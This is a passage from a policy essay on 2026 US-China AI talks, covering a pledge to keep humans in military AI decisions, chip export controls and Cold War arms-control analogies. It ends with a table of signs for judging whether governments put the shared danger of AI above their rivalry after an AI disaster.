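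Trump objected to shared rules, and the September agreement contained none. A leader who believes he is ahead has reason to avoid rules that might let the other side catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China has no reason to accept a freeze either, because it is behind but close enough to think it can catch up. He thought September's limited results might be near the most that the relationship would allow.

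In November, however, the talks widened. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump told Fox News that both men wanted AI safety regulations and would work together on reasonable ones (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Trump says he and Xi want moderate AI rules*). This was nearly the opposite of what he had said in September. But at the Asia-Pacific summit that week, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

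Bessent then announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This promise would cover more than the one Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, which concerned only the use of nuclear weapons. But a commander who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute could claim to have met the condition. VOA notes that neither government put the promise in a written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, adds that China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

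UDN reported that the second formal session was due on 27 November. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri, the critic of deregulation, proposed an agenda in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026). He wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to limits on each country's own companies, which neither government had yet accepted from the other.

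### The same officials talk and restrict

These events don't support the simple prediction that security-minded officials close talks. Bessent, who had said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, went on to lead the American side of the dialogue. His Treasury and the National Security Council also wrote November's restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Commerce Department issued the restrictions three days before the presidents met. China objected, but the meeting went ahead, and Xi called there for more co-ordination against AI's dangers (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

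The spying allegations around Nvidia were serious enough that its chief executive resigned before the Shenzhen summit, but Mint reports that Bessent said the affair did not come up with the Chinese. The Canadian spy case of 1946 did more damage because Truman was considering whether to share control of the atomic bomb. A spy scandal could do less damage in 2026 because nobody was offering to share a frontier model.

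The AI talks are limited evidence on this question. They depend on a wider trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, and they could lapse over a dispute about soybeans or tariffs. The lead negotiators are economic officials, rather than generals or the intelligence chief who heads the Super Intelligence Force. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, but they discussed encounters at sea and in the air (Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting*, 2026). It is therefore still largely unknown how defence ministries would handle AI talks.

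National-security thinking does seem to have affected what the two governments discussed. They were willing to talk about risks, tests and human control, none of which would slow either country's laboratories. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The talks of 1946, by contrast, aimed at giving up the bomb and produced no agreement.

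### When has the shared danger mattered more?

In the earlier cases, governments accepted limits when they had little to lose by them. The United States gave up biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers stopped testing in the atmosphere because they could continue underground. Chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs. In 1946, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a substitute for the atomic bomb.

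The agreements also worked better when cheating was easy to detect. Aircraft and ground stations could detect debris from an atmospheric test thousands of kilometres away, whereas a laboratory growing anthrax looks much like one making vaccines. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that governments may sign a treaty they can't check, but that its effect will then depend on good faith.

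Another condition was that people could not easily blame the enemy. American tests dropped fallout on Americans, and Soviet tests contaminated milk in the Soviet Union. Outside scientists could measure the fallout, so officials had trouble explaining it away. After the Sverdlovsk accident, Soviet officials controlled both the evidence and the explanation, and the accident only increased distrust.

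Finally, the test ban applied to both superpowers on the same day, so neither was left exposed while it waited for the other. Baruch and Gromyko each proposed a sequence of steps that would have left the other's country weaker for months or years.

A handful of cases can't prove that all these conditions are necessary. Shifts in the balance of power and leaders' beliefs about the danger also matter, as Sears argued. But the conditions suggest that some AI agreements would be much easier than others. If Washington told Beijing about a failed safeguard, Chinese engineers could check their own models without trusting anyone, and the United States would lose little unless it had hoped to exploit the fault. A government would also give up little by promising to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but that promise would be much harder to check because the government could change the software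 in minutes.

A pause in training frontier models would be the hardest measure to agree on. Both governments think such models may decide military contests, so a pause would be a large sacrifice. A disaster might make the sacrifice seem smaller by convincing leaders that the models are unsafe for their owners as well. Compliance would still be hard to check, because satellites can find large data centres but can't show which program is running inside. Inspectors or monitoring equipment would therefore have to be ready before the leaders changed their minds.

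Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that fatal AI mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Even after such an error, reconsidering could take years, judging by the nine that passed between Castle Bravo and the test ban.

### How to tell which fear prevailed

After an AI disaster, friendly statements between rival governments would reveal very little, because governments that fear only each other still have good reasons to hold summits and prevent misunderstandings. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline while both were still adding to their arsenals. Choices that require a government to give something up would be more informative.

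| Choice after the disaster | If fear of the shared danger prevails | If fear of the rival prevails |
|---|---|---|
| What to tell the rival about the fault | Enough for its engineers to check their own models | Nothing, while intelligence agencies see whether the rival's models can be attacked the same way |
| Which models to stop | Every model with the fault, including the armed forces' own | Commercial and foreign models only |
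| Whom to inspect | Its own data centres as well as the rival's | The rival's data centres only |
| What to do with chip controls | Offer to relax them in return for limits that inspectors can check | Tighten them whatever the rival offers |
| What to do if the first talks fail | Propose something smaller, as negotiators did in 1963 | Cite the failure as a reason to speed up |

Some of these signs would be unclear in the first weeks. A government might withhold details of a fault because investigators did not yet understand it, or tighten chip controls because it suspected a foreign attack. It would be fairer to judge its conduct after the inquiry had found a cause. If the cause was a fault that every laboratory's models might share, and the government still did not tell its rival about it, that would be strong evidence that the government had adopted the national framing.

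The most revealing choice would be whether to switch off a faulty model that American forces were using while Chinese forces might still be using theirs. Switching it off would make sense only if the president feared the model more than China. Halting a company's model would reveal less, because a president can do that and still claim to be strengthening the country against China.
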